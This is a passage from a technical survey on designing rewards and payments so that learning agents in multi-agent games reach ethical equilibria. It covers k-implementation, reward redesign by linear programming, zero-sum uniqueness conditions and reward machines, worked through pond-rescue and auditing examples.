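As the method grew more practical, the formal goal weakened from a best-ethical dominant equilibrium in 2023 to at least one best-ethical Nash equilibrium in 2025. The change began in 2024, when Mayoral Macau and colleagues repeated the 2023 definition but aimed only for at least one approximate Nash equilibrium to be approximately best-ethical. In the companion paper, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no theoretical guarantee of ethical behaviour.

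Mayoral-Macau and colleagues go beyond the definition by looking for a weight at which the reference policy has a higher combined return than any other equilibrium. At the pond, a weight of 1.01 is enough to achieve this. The reference policy is then the best equilibrium for everybody, but helping is still too risky for any agent that isn't almost certain its partner will help too.

The final experiment is some evidence that other people's agents would learn the ethical equilibrium anyway, since the independent learners had no shared critic, unlike the agents in the search. Both groups used proximal policy optimisation, however, and all five agents in each group used the same method. The result doesn't show what a different algorithm would learn, or what would happen if one owner's agent joined four from elsewhere. (Whether independent learners converge at all is a separate question.)

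Other learners would at least have a reason to donate, because donating a spare apple still brings an immediate reward whatever the partners do, as it did with two agents. A game like the pond, where how much an agent loses by helping depends on the partner, would be a harder test. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues plan to try other games, including an ethical version of a cleaning game, but say they must build them first.

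A designer could run a more direct test in the existing game by fixing four agents at their learned policies and retraining the fifth with several different algorithms. If any algorithm found a policy that gave the fifth agent a higher combined return, the learned joint policy would not be a Nash equilibrium. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report no such test.

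## Payments that depend on what the others do

Making helping dominant at the pond is expensive if the moral reward depends only on an agent's own action. It costs much less if an agent's payment can also depend on what the other agent does. In one-shot games, where all agents act once and at the same time, there is an exact formula for the cost.

### Promises in place of rules

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first published in 2003) considers an outsider who can influence a game only by promising payments to the players. Each player $i$ is promised a payment $V_i(x) \ge 0$ that depends on the joint action $x$, which changes the player's payoff from $U_i(x)$ to $U_i(x) + V_i(x)$. The outsider can't change the rules, forbid actions or collect fines.

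The theory assumes only that no player uses a dominated action. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the others do and strictly better in at least one case. The promises implement a set $O$ of desired joint actions if every combination of undominated actions in the new game belongs to $O$. They are a $k$-implementation if the outsider also pays at most $k$ in total at each of these combinations. Promises for other joint actions don't count towards $k$, because the players never collect them.

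Suppose two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast one to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. Sharing halves these payoffs to 3 and 2. To get the agents to choose different providers, the outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does best with the fast provider whether agent 2 chooses fast (13 against 4) or slow (6 against 2). Agent 2 does best with the slow provider whether agent 1 chooses fast (4 against 3) or slow (12 against 6). They therefore choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing.

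### The price of a target

For a single target $z$ in a finite game, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible cost is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i})\big].$$

Each term is the most that player $i$ could gain by deviating alone from the target.

To see why the outsider can't pay less, note that payments for actions other than $z_i$ only make those actions more attractive, so the outsider can drop them. For $z_i$ to dominate, the promise must then satisfy

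$$V_i(z_i, x_{-i}) \ge \max_{x_i}\big[U_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, x_{-i})\big]$$

for every combination $x_{-i}$ of the others' actions. One of these combinations is $z_{-i}$, where the others play their parts. That is the case that actually occurs, so the outsider has to pay at least the amount in the formula.

The outsider also needn't pay more. It can promise exactly this amount when the others play their parts, and more than enough in every other case. The surplus provides the strict inequality that dominance requires, and nobody collects it, because the others' target actions are dominant too. (The proof assumes that every player has at least two actions.)

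The sum is zero exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium, so a designer can make any existing pure equilibrium dominant for free. This helps with the two heavy doors, where neither door was ethically dominant. In a one-shot version, the agents earn 1 each if they choose the same door and nothing otherwise. Suppose the designer promises 1 to any agent that goes left while the other goes right. Going left then earns 1 whatever the other agent does, and going right earns 1 only if the other agent also goes right. Left is now dominant, and when both agents choose it, neither collects the promised payment, whereas they would collect a moral reward for choosing the left door each time they chose it.

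The formula also shows that making the target dominant costs the designer no more than making it an equilibrium, since even an equilibrium requires paying each player its largest gain from deviating. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who promises payments and assumes that the other players settle on whichever equilibrium suits the leader best. That assumption does not reduce the payments for a designer with a single pure target.

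### The rescue game

At the pond, when one agent helps, the other gains 1 by ignoring, so the designer must pay 2 in total to have both help. The designer promises each agent 1 if both help, and 3.01 to an agent who helps alone. With these payments, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Agent 2 helps | Agent 2 ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 helps** | 0, 0 | 0.01, 0 |
| **Agent 1 ignores** | 0, 0.01 | 0, 0 |

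Helping is now weakly dominant because it gives an agent the same payoff as ignoring if the other agent helps, and 0.01 more if the other doesn't. The designer actually pays 2.

Weak dominance still leaves a bad equilibrium. If agent 1 helps, agent 2 is indifferent, so agent 1 helping alone is also a Nash equilibrium, in which the designer pays 3.01. The theory excludes this outcome because agent 2 would be using a dominated action, but a Q-learner whose partner always helps has no reason to prefer helping. Raising the joint payment from 1 to 1.01 each solves this by making helping strictly dominant. Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016), in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation*, point out that moving from weak to strict dominance need only cost an arbitrarily small amount.

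A uniform reward, which an agent gets for helping regardless of what the other agent does, has to exceed 3. The two schemes compare as follows in the amount of reward they give out.

| What the agents do | Paid under a uniform reward of 3.01 | Paid under contingent promises |
|---|---|---|
| Both help | 6.02 | 2.02 |
| One helps | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 |

The contingent scheme never pays more than the other scheme, even when an agent makes a mistake or is still exploring. If both agents chose at random, it would pay an average of 2.01 per round, while the other would pay 3.01.

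The same scheme fixes the procedure that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proposed in 2023, which stops at a weight just above 1 in the pond example. Keeping that weight and promising a lone helper 2 more gives the payments in the table. So in a one-shot game, a designer who has found a weight that makes the target an equilibrium can add promises that make it dominant, and pays nothing extra if the agents follow the target.

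### What the saving requires

The designer has to observe what both agents did, since the payment for helping depends on whether the other agent helped too. Even that may not be enough if the agents know something the designer doesn't. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe a player who learns privately which of two situations it is in, and who should choose action U in the first and action D in the second. The designer sees only the action, so the promised payments must be the same in both situations. In the first, D earns 7 more than U, so the designer must pay at least 7 more for U than for D. In the second, U earns 1 more than D, so the designer must pay at least 1 more for D than for U. No payments can meet both conditions, whatever the budget.

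The agents also have to believe the promise. An agent that reasons about the game can respond to a payment it never receives, but a learner that knows only its past rewards has to help alone a few times and collect the 3.01 before the promise affects it. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows that the designer's total cost can still grow more slowly than the number of rounds. It considers learners whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. The designer makes each learner's target action strictly dominant but leaves payoffs unchanged when everyone plays the target, so design costs arise only in rounds where someone deviates.

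At the pond, leaving the target's payoff unchanged would require fines, because both agents helping is not an equilibrium of the original game. A fine of 3.01 for ignoring would be enough, since an agent loses 1 or 3 by helping. Nobody would end up paying the fine, and it would not depend on what the other agent did. These are advantages over either kind of payment, but the fine leaves each agent with −1 where it used to get 0, so an owner who was free to withdraw an agent would do so. Payments avoid this problem, and they are the only tool for an outsider who cannot collect fines.

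Large promises can be dangerous even if they cost nothing in theory, because agents might collude to collect them, as Monderer and Tennenholtz warn. In the example with two providers, the agents earn 10 between them when they separate. If both choose the fast provider, they earn 16, including 10 from the outsider, so agent 1 could profitably bribe agent 2 to choose it too. At the pond, a promise of 3.01 leaves a lone helper with 0.01, less than the 0.02 the two would earn by helping together. A promise of 10 would leave the pair with 7 to share. The designer should therefore promise only slightly more than dominance requires.

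Contingent payments also break the 2023 paper's equal-treatment rule, because an agent earns 1.01 for helping if the other helps too and 3.01 if it helps alone. This seems defensible at the pond, where both agents face the same terms and a lone helper loses more. It is harder to defend in the provider example, where the outsider's choice alone decides that agent 1 gets 6 and agent 2 gets 4. Monderer and Tennenholtz offer a remedy in which the outsider draws a joint action at random, privately recommends to each agent its part, and promises a large payment to any agent that obeys when another doesn't. They prove that this costs the outsider nothing if the lottery is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that each agent does best to follow its recommendation if the others follow theirs. In the provider example, tossing a fair coin to decide who gets the fast provider gives each agent 5 on average.

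A designer with bad intentions can use the same theorem to harm the players. In *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*, Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) describe two prisoners who would betray each other and serve three years each. A police commander promises leniency to a prisoner who confesses when the other does not. Confessing becomes the dominant strategy, so both prisoners confess and serve four years each. Neither receives leniency, because the other also confessed.

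The pond is vulnerable in the same way at an ethical weight of 1.5, where both agents ignoring is still an equilibrium. An outsider could promise 0.51 to any agent that ignored while the other helped. Ignoring would become dominant, so both agents would ignore and the outsider would pay nothing. At weights above 3, the outsider would have to pay each agent $w - 3$, which is only 0.01 at a weight of 3.01. A designer who expects such interference needs a wider margin than dominance alone requires.

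### Accepting several outcomes

Accepting any of several outcomes can reduce the designer's cost. Eidenbenz and colleagues give a two-player game with four acceptable joint actions, where securing any particular one costs 11 but ensuring that the players choose one of the four costs 2. This flexibility doesn't help at the pond, where the cheapest way to get at least one rescuer is still to have both agents help, which costs 2. Having agent 1 help alone would cost 3, and leaving agent 2 free to help or not would still cost up to 3.

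*Game Implementation* (Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues, 2023) works out when a designer can, at no cost, get each agent to choose only from a set of allowed actions. This is possible if, for every excluded action, the agent has an allowed action that is at least as good against every combination of the others' allowed actions. The paper suggests reading the allowed actions as the moral ones, in which case the condition describes a self-enforcing morality.

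This suits the rescue with a rope or a boat, where neither tool is dominant at any weight. Once the weight is large enough that using the rope is better than ignoring the emergency, whichever tool the partner picks, the set "help with either tool" meets the condition. The designer can then rule out ignoring the emergency without dictating the tool or adding any payment beyond the moral reward.

Checking the condition for a given set is easy. Finding the cheapest promises is harder, because the players' undominated actions could be any subset of the desired set, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the set's size. Researchers took two decades to establish how hard the problem is. Monderer and Tennenholtz offered a proof that it is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that have none known. They also gave a fast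 algorithm for an "exact" version, in which every desired action must stay undominated. Eidenbenz and colleagues found that both were wrong. In the game used for the proof, cheap promises worked in cases where the proof required them to be impossible, and the algorithm gave a cost of 5 in an example where 3 was enough.

Deng and colleagues gave correct proofs that the problem is hard for six players, and for two players if a random mixture of actions can also dominate. Chen and colleagues then proved that it is NP-hard for two players with ordinary dominance, even when the budget is zero, and that the exact version is also NP-hard. They also found an error in the algorithm that Eidenbenz and colleagues had proposed as a replacement, and fixed the algorithm for a large class of games.

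These results concern the worst case, and they don't affect a designer with a single target, who can use the formula. For sets, Deng and colleagues put a separate limit on the payment to each player, which makes the problem easier for standard optimisation software to solve. On 500 random two-player games with ten actions each, the resulting cost was on average within 1% of the true minimum. If each player's desired actions are consecutive, their version also has a fast algorithm for supermodular games, in which a higher action becomes more attractive as the others choose higher ones. The rescue game is supermodular if helping counts as the higher action, because a partner reduces the helper's loss from 3 to 1.

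### Rewards from a fixed list

Many designers can't offer a reward of 1.01 because they award grades, star ratings or whole coins. In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask when a designer who must choose every reward from a fixed list can make a target the only equilibrium. Their designer replaces the whole reward table and may lower entries as well as raise them. The cost is the total absolute change across the table, so raising a reward adds to the cost even if no agent ever receives it.

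Two payoff levels are enough to make any target strictly dominant, for any number of agents. The designer gives each agent the higher level when it plays its target action and the lower level otherwise, whatever the others do. Each agent then does strictly better by playing its target action, so the target is the only equilibrium, even if agents can randomise. A single level would not be enough, because all actions would tie.

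At the pond, the levels 0 and 1 give 1 for helping and 0 for ignoring. Each agent's reward for helping rises by 2 if the other agent helps and by 4 if it doesn't, so the changes total 12 across both agents. No table of whole numbers that makes helping strictly dominant is closer to the original, because the reward for helping starts 1 below the reward for ignoring if the other agent helps and 3 below if it doesn't, and it has to end at least 1 above in both cases.

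This scheme gives the same reward for the same act but needs no reward of 3, because it erases the individual losses of 1 and 3. A designer can do that if it sets the losses itself, as with points or wages. If helping drains an agent's battery or damages it, the loss remains and the designer can only add a payment to offset it. With whole coins, making helping strictly dominant would then require payments of 2 each when both help and 4 for a lone helper. The designer would actually pay 4 in total, almost double what it would pay if payments were divisible.

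Two-player zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, need three levels. A single number in each cell, agent 1's reward, now has to deter both agents. If agent 1 deviates from the target, the number must fall, and if agent 2 deviates, it must rise. The target therefore needs one level below it and one above. With the levels −1, 0 and 1, the construction by Han and colleagues looks like this:

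| | Agent 2 plays its target | Agent 2 plays anything else |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays its target** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays anything else** | −1 | 0 |

The target is a strict equilibrium in pure actions, and in a zero-sum game such an equilibrium is unique. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give agent 1 the same reward, here 0, and each agent's policy in one equilibrium is also a best response to the other agent's policy in any other. A different equilibrium policy for agent 1 would therefore have to earn 0 against agent 2's target action. But any policy that sometimes plays another action earns less than 0 on average against it, and the same reasoning applies to agent 2. In this table, both target actions are also strictly dominant, which is more than Han and colleagues require.

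A fixed list also gives the designer an exact optimum, because there is a definite next level. When payments can be any real number, no strictly dominant scheme at the pond is the cheapest, because the designer can always reduce a payment further, for example from 1.01 to 1.001. For general games, the algorithm by Han and colleagues handles each agent and each combination of the others' actions separately. It tries every level for the target action and moves each alternative to the nearest level on the list, or to the level just below the target's if the nearest one is too high. It then keeps the version with the smallest total change.

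The computing time still depends on the size of the reward table, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million joint actions, and the game has a table of that size for every state.

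## Redesigning the rewards of a whole Markov game

In a one-shot game, a designer only has to outweigh each agent's immediate gain from deviating, but an action in a Markov game also affects the next state and everyone's later rewards. Changing the reward in one state can therefore change behaviour in earlier states, and agents can reward or punish each other for earlier actions. Research on reward redesign starts from a target joint policy and computes rewards that lead the agents to follow it. Garrido-Merchán likens this to mechanism design, where the designer chooses an outcome and then works out rules that produce it.

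### A linear program for dominance

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a method for games that end after a known number of steps, $H$. It values a joint action on the assumption that everyone follows the target $\pi$ from the next step onwards:

$$Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s, a) = R_{i,h}(s, a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi}_{i,h+1}(s')$$

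Here $h$ is the current step, and $V^{\pi}_{i,h+1}(s')$ is agent $i$'s total reward from state $s'$ under the target, without discounting. The target is a Markov perfect dominant strategy equilibrium with margin $\iota$ if

$$Q^{\pi}_{i,h}\big(s, (\pi_{i,h}(s), a_{-i})\big) \ge Q^{\pi}_{i,h}\big(s, (a_i, a_{-i})\big) + \iota$$

for every agent, step and state, every alternative action $a_i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions. The designer looks for rewards between $-b$ and $b$ that meet these conditions with the smallest total change from the original rewards.

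Because the target is fixed, each $Q$ value is a weighted sum of rewards with known weights, so the conditions are linear and standard software can solve the problem as a linear program. If the agents know the game exactly, a solution exists for any margin up to $2b$. The designer can set the reward to $b$ for the target action and $-b$ for everything else in every state. All states then have the same future value, so the $Q$ values differ only through the immediate reward.

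The pond has one state and one step, so the program is easy to solve by hand. To make helping better than ignoring by $\iota$, whatever the other agent does, each agent's rewards must change by $(1 + \iota) + (3 + \iota)$, for a total of $8 + 4\iota$. At a margin of 1 the total is 12, the same as for the whole-number table that changes the rewards least.

The rewards of a longer game can be redesigned by solving a small program for each state, working back from the last step. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* that this can change the rewards more than necessary, because changes to later rewards can replace changes to earlier ones. Suppose two agents come to one of four identical ponds at random and then return to a station that records who helped. The agents have no choices at the station, so a state-by-state method leaves its rewards alone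 and changes the tables for all four ponds, by 12 each and 48 in total. A program for the whole game can instead add rewards at the station, giving 2 to each agent if both helped and 4 to an agent that helped alone. These rewards work for all four ponds, so the total change is only 12.

The only advantage is that the designer changes fewer rewards, since two agents that help together receive 2 each under both designs. McMahan and colleagues also consider a measure that weights each change by how often the target policy leads to it, and the two designs are equal by that measure.

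The state-by-state method can also fail to find a solution that exists. Suppose all rewards must be between −1 and 1, and a forbidden shortcut leads to a state worth 1, while the permitted route leads to a state worth −1. Even if the designer rewards the permitted route with 1 and the shortcut with −1, both total 0. Changing the later rewards as well solves the problem.

### Attackers and designers

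Much of this research describes the designer as an attacker. Wu and colleagues study agents that learn from a fixed record of past play, where an attacker alters the recorded rewards to steer them towards a harmful policy. The mathematics is the same for an ethical target, and Wu and colleagues note that a benevolent entity could use their method to improve social welfare.

Agents that learn from records are uncertain about the true rewards, so the designer needs a margin large enough to cover that uncertainty. If each estimated reward could be off by $\rho$, a solution is guaranteed for margins up to $2b - (H+1)\rho$. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\rho = 0.1$, this guarantees a margin of 1 in a 9-step game but no margin in a 19-step game. The record must also include every joint action in every state, even combinations that no sensible agents would choose, because dominance depends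 on those cases too.

The method assumes that each agent can see the joint actions in the record, though it doesn't need to see the others' rewards. Wu and colleagues give a game where an agent's first action earns 3 or 1, depending on the other agent, and its second action earns 2 or 0. Whatever the other agent does, the first action earns 1 more. But the second might look better to an agent that sees only its own actions and rewards, if the other agent happened to behave in such a way that the first action mostly earned 1 and the second mostly earned 2.

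Dominance requires more reward changes as the number of agents grows. With five agents and seven actions each, as in the gathering game, the designer has to check $5 \times 7^4 = 12{,}005$ combinations of an agent and the others' actions in every state at every step. In the worst case, the designer has to change the rewards in all of them, so the minimum total change grows exponentially with the number of agents. Wu and colleagues regard this as the trade-off for assuming so little about how the agents learn.

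### Dominance at each step is not dominance over policies

The 2023 definition by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues requires a dominant policy to be a best response to every policy the other agents might follow. The linear program's condition is weaker because it lets the other agents take any action now but assumes they follow the target policy afterwards.

Suppose two agents audit each other's accounts at every step. Each agent can comply by reporting honestly, which earns it 1, or violate the rules by covering up a problem, which earns it nothing but gives the other agent 3.

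| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent 1 violates** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

At each step, an agent earns 1 more by complying than by violating, whatever the other agent does. If both agents will comply from the next step onwards, complying now is better by 1, so the target "always comply" passes the test with a margin of 1.

Now suppose the game continues indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.8, and the state records whether both agents violated last time. Each agent follows the policy "violate if we both did so last time, and otherwise comply". If they start in the state of mutual violation, each gets 3 at every step, for a discounted total of $3/(1 - 0.8) = 15$. An agent that complies instead gets 4 now and 1 at every later step, for a total of $4 + 0.8 \times 5 = 8$. Violating is therefore the best response, so always complying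 is not a dominant policy.

This arrangement fails if the agents know which step is the last. At that step there is no future cooperation to protect, so both agents comply. Violating at the second-to-last step therefore gains them nothing later, so they comply there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. This is why Wu and colleagues can prove that a target with a positive margin is the only equilibrium of its kind in a finite-horizon game. The argument doesn't hold if the agents don't know when the game will end. A game that continues after each step with probability 0.8 gives them the same incentives as a discount factor of 0.8.

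Even in a two-step game, always complying isn't a dominant policy. Suppose the partner violates at step 2 only if the agent violated at step 1. Violating at step 1 then loses the agent 1 at that step and gains it 3 at the next. A rational partner wouldn't follow this policy, because violating at step 2 is against its own interest, but a badly trained one might. With a finite horizon, the linear program therefore relies on the agents expecting one another to act in their own interest at later steps.

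To make complying dominant over policies, the designer has to allow for the most tempting partner, one that complies until the agent violates once and then violates forever. That single violation gains the agent 3 at every later step, which has a present value of $0.8 \times 15 = 12$, so complying must earn more than 12 extra per step. In general, the required margin is $3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which rises to 57 at a discount factor of 0.95.

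Reducing what a violation gives the other agent may be easier. With a margin of 1, complying is dominant if each violation gives the other agent less than 0.25, because the later gains are then worth less than $4 \times 0.25 = 1$.

The kind of contingent promise that works in one-shot games can backfire here. Suppose the designer promises an extra 7.01 to any agent that complies while the other violates, in order to break up mutual violation. Complying is then worth 15.01 instead of 8, just above the 15 from violating. But the agents can now take turns violating, and each receives 11.01 every second step. For the agent about to violate, this is worth $0.8 \times 11.01/(1 - 0.64) \approx 24.5$, compared with 5 if both comply forever. If the agents go back to complying as soon as either breaks the pattern, taking turns is an equilibrium, and the designer pays 7.01 at every step.

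### Unique equilibria in zero-sum games

Instead of making the target dominant, a designer can make it the only equilibrium. This is simplest in two-player zero-sum games, where the target only has to be a strict equilibrium, meaning that either agent does worse by deviating alone. In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) extended this to finite Markov games by requiring the target to be strict in every state at every step, and again obtained a linear program. With ten actions per agent, a strict equilibrium requires 18 comparisons in each state, compared with 180 for strict dominance.

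Sometimes the designer wants agents to randomise, for example so that every customer gets served or every road gets used. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, worked out when a pair of randomised policies can be the unique equilibrium of a zero-sum game. In each state, every action an agent uses must earn the same against the other agent's policy, and every unused action must earn less.

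These conditions don't guarantee that the equilibrium is unique. If all rewards are zero, two agents that choose at random are in equilibrium, but so is every other pair of policies. Wu and colleagues therefore also require that a matrix built from the rewards of the actions in use be invertible, which guarantees that the equations for the agents' probabilities have only one solution.

Both agents must therefore use the same number of actions in each state. Suppose agent 1 uses two actions and agent 2 uses three. Agent 2's three probabilities must make agent 1's two actions equally good and add up to 1. These conditions give two equations in three unknowns, so other solutions exist nearby. Apart from this requirement, the target can be any pair of policies, and the designer can choose any value for the game strictly between $-Hb$ and $Hb$.

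Invertibility isn't a linear condition, so the algorithm first solves the problem without it, then adds a tiny random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game. This makes the matrix invertible with probability 1 and leaves the target in equilibrium. In one example, Wu and colleagues start with a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors where players should use two of the actions three times as often as the others. Changing one reward from 1 to 3, along with its mirror image, makes it optimal to use all five equally often. On random games with 512 actions per player, the program took about 10 seconds on a laptop.

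Wu and colleagues distinguish a one-time cost, for changing entries in a published table, from a "forever cost", which the designer incurs each time the agents play. If the target is a single joint action, the forever cost can be zero, as in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*. Wu and colleagues also remark that if the one-time cost is a sum over states, the problem splits into one small problem per state. That can't be true in general, because the saving at the four ponds is also possible in zero-sum games. If only one agent has a choice and the other receives the opposite reward, changing one later reward can still replace four earlier changes.

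These results have limited use for ethical design because few ethical environments are zero-sum. At the pond, both agents lose by helping, and giving them the same ethical reward for the same act doesn't make one agent's gain the other's loss.

### Strict equilibria in other games

McMahan and colleagues drop the zero-sum assumption and require only that the target be a strict equilibrium. Outside zero-sum games, a strict equilibrium needn't be unique. In the pond example with an ethical weight of 1.5, it is a strict equilibrium for both agents to help, and also for both to ignore.

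Their prediction therefore depends on what each agent expects the others to do. A rational agent will follow the target if it expects everyone else to follow it. McMahan and colleagues suggest that the designer publicly recommend the target and let the agents check that it is strict. A recommendation may be enough if the agents trust one another to follow it, but strictness alone gives them no reason for that trust.

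The indifference principle implies that only deterministic policies can be strict Nash equilibria. Private recommendations, like those in the provider example, also allow strict equilibria in which behaviour is random. Suppose a coordinator at the pond tosses a coin and tells one agent to help and the other to ignore. An agent told to help knows that the other will ignore, and vice versa. If the designer promises 3.01 to a lone helper and nothing otherwise, an agent told to help gains 0.01 by obeying, and an agent told to ignore would lose 1 by helping. Obeying is therefore strictly better in both cases, and each agent has to do the rescuing equally often.

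McMahan and colleagues prove that a designer can make a plan of this kind strict exactly when any two recommendations an agent might receive imply different probabilities for the others' actions. If the coordinator tossed a separate coin for each agent, an agent would learn nothing about its partner from its own recommendation. The designer would then have to make helping better than ignoring for an agent told to help and worse for an agent told to ignore, which is impossible when both face the same partner behaviour. If agents must decide whether to obey before seeing their recommendations, it is enough that at least two of an agent's recommendations differ in this way. In a Markov game, meeting the relevant condition in every state at every step is sufficient.

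The size of the margin matters when agents are only roughly rational. McMahan and colleagues model an agent that accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and show that the designer then needs a margin above $\varepsilon$. Even then, the agent may occasionally violate the rule. An agent that ignores the emergency with probability $p$ loses only $p$ times the margin, so with a tolerance of 0.1 and a margin of 2 it could ignore 5% of emergencies. McMahan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a deviating agent never plays the target action, which seems a poor description of a learner that explores.

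### Three aims and what they cost

The three aims of designers of ethical environments require incentives of different sizes. The table gives the smallest incentives that achieve each aim in the auditing game and at the pond. Rewards at the pond depend only on an agent's own action, and an extra 0.01 breaks ties.

| Aim | Auditing game: extra reward for complying, per step | Pond: total moral reward when both help |
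|---|---|---|
| Some equilibrium is good | Above 0 | 2.02 |
| All equilibria are good | Above 2.4 | 4.02 |
| Good behaviour is dominant | Above 12 | 6.02 |

The figure of 2.4 comes from comparing what the agents gain together from violations with what they could gain by stopping. Let complying earn $m$ extra, and let $z$ be the highest number of violations per step, on average, that an equilibrium reaches. Each violation loses the violator $m$ and gives the other agent 3. At its peak, the equilibrium therefore gives the two agents at most $5(3 - m)z$ more in total than complying for ever. An agent that starts complying at once still receives whatever the other's current violation gives it, and these gains add up to $3z$ across the two agents. An equilibrium with violations therefore needs $5(3-m)z \ge 3z$, which means that $m$ is at most 2.4. Below 2.4, the mutual-violation policies are an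 equilibrium.

At the pond, the designer can make both agents helping the only equilibrium by giving them different rewards for helping. A reward of 3.01 makes helping dominant for agent 2. Agent 1 can then count on agent 2 to help, so a reward of 1.01 is enough for it. Agent 1 has no dominant action, since it would ignore if agent 2 did, but agent 2 never has a reason to ignore. If both agents must receive the same reward for the same act, the designer can't give agent 1 the smaller reward.

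Making all equilibria good seems the most sensible aim if the designer expects agents to reach some equilibrium but can't tell which. Dominance is worth the extra effort when agents may not reach an equilibrium at all, for example because an agent may face partners that are still learning or badly trained.

### Rewards with memory

In equilibrium design, the designer supplies a goal instead of a target policy. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) expresses the goal as a logical formula about the course of play, such as "someone delivers goods again and again". The designer adds rewards to states and asks whether a good equilibrium exists (weak implementation) or whether all equilibria are good (strong implementation).

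Rewards that depend only on the current state can't always achieve the goal. Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, describe a robot that should carry goods from one location to another through the left corridor, because the right one is under maintenance. The robot has no preferences of its own. The designer gets 2 for each delivery and 1 for each use of the left corridor, minus the reward it gives the robot, which can be at most 1 per step.

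If the designer pays 1 for every arrival at the destination, the robot earns the same by either corridor. It may use the right one, and the designer then averages $(2-1)/3 = 1/3$ per step over each three-step round trip. If the designer pays only when the robot arrives from the left corridor, the robot always goes left and the designer's average rises to $(1 + 2 - 1)/3 = 2/3$. But the payment now depends on the robot's previous location, so the reward rule needs memory.

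A reward machine provides this memory. It is a small automaton whose state changes as the game proceeds, and it sets each agent's reward based on both that state and the game's. Combining the machine with the game gives an ordinary Markov game with more states, so the usual definitions of equilibrium still apply. The agents may need to see the machine's state, because otherwise they can't tell what reward an action will bring.

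Memory could fix a flaw in the gathering game, where an agent with spare apples can take a donated apple back and donate it again for another reward. A reward machine could count the apples each agent has wrongly taken from the box and withhold the reward for that many later donations. Breaking the norm would then earn no extra praise, so the two moral maxima would no longer conflict in this way.

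Najib and Perelli show that the designer can do still better by paying the robot less often. Paying for every second delivery raises the designer's average to 5/6, and paying for every $k$-th delivery raises it to $1 - 1/(3k)$. The average approaches 1 as $k$ grows but never reaches it, so no machine is optimal. This result depends on the robot caring only about its long-run average reward. With a discount factor of 0.8, a payment 30 steps ahead is worth about 0.1% of its face value, and even a slight preference for the other corridor would outweigh it.

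Najib and Perelli's designer wants to raise its payoff, after paying the agents, by more than a given amount in the best equilibrium or, in a second version of the problem, in the worst. They turn the problem into a game with one more player, whose actions are the possible payments, and show that a machine for the original game corresponds to a strategy for that player. Both versions are at least as hard as standard problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The linear programs avoid this difficulty because the designer has already chosen the target and only needs to find rewards for it.

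### Choosing norms by their effect on values

A designer can forbid certain actions instead of changing rewards, and judge this rule, or norm, by its effect on what people value. Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, measure how well a norm serves a value by giving each change of state a score from −1 to 1 and averaging the scores over all the courses of play the norm allows.

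Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two agents earn 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 9 and the other earns 0. They score play on equality, based on the gap between the agents' accumulated wealth, and on personal gain, based on the latest reward. The scores for a single round are as follows.

| Joint action | Equality | Agent 1's gain |
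|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1/3 |
| Only agent 1 defects | −1 | 1 |
| Only agent 2 defects | −1 | −1 |
| Both defect | 1 | −1/3 |

A norm that forbids defection would improve gain for self-interested agents but make no difference to equality. Without the norm, both agents would defect, scoring 1 for equality and −1/3 for gain. With it, they score 1 for equality and 1/3 for gain. Averaging the four joint actions possible without the norm instead gives a baseline of 0 on both values, which makes the norm appear to improve equality as well. A designer should therefore compare the behaviour that agents would adopt under each norm, which again requires predicting their equilibrium.

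Montes and Sierra define an equilibrium for agents that pursue the value itself. In an alignment equilibrium, no agent can improve its own alignment score if only that agent changes its strategy. When both agents cooperate with fixed probabilities, every pair of equal probabilities is an alignment equilibrium for equality. This includes both agents always defecting, which is perfectly equal but earns each of them half of what mutual cooperation would. The choice of value therefore matters as much to an ethical designer as the choice of norm.

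A norm is more powerful than a reward if someone can enforce it. In the auditing game, a rule that made false reports impossible would remove the problem at any discount factor, and the designer wouldn't have to compute a margin. Najib and Perelli point out that enforcement isn't always possible, and cite London's charge for driving polluting vehicles as a case where the authorities rely on incentives. A designer who uses rewards still has to detect false reports, but doesn't have to prevent them.

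## Whether independent learners reach the intended behaviour

Changing the rewards changes which policy is best for each agent, but the agents still have to learn that policy. When each agent learns from its own experience while the others are learning too, they may settle on different policies instead. The easiest case to analyse is a one-shot game that the same agents play many times.

### Regret and dominated actions

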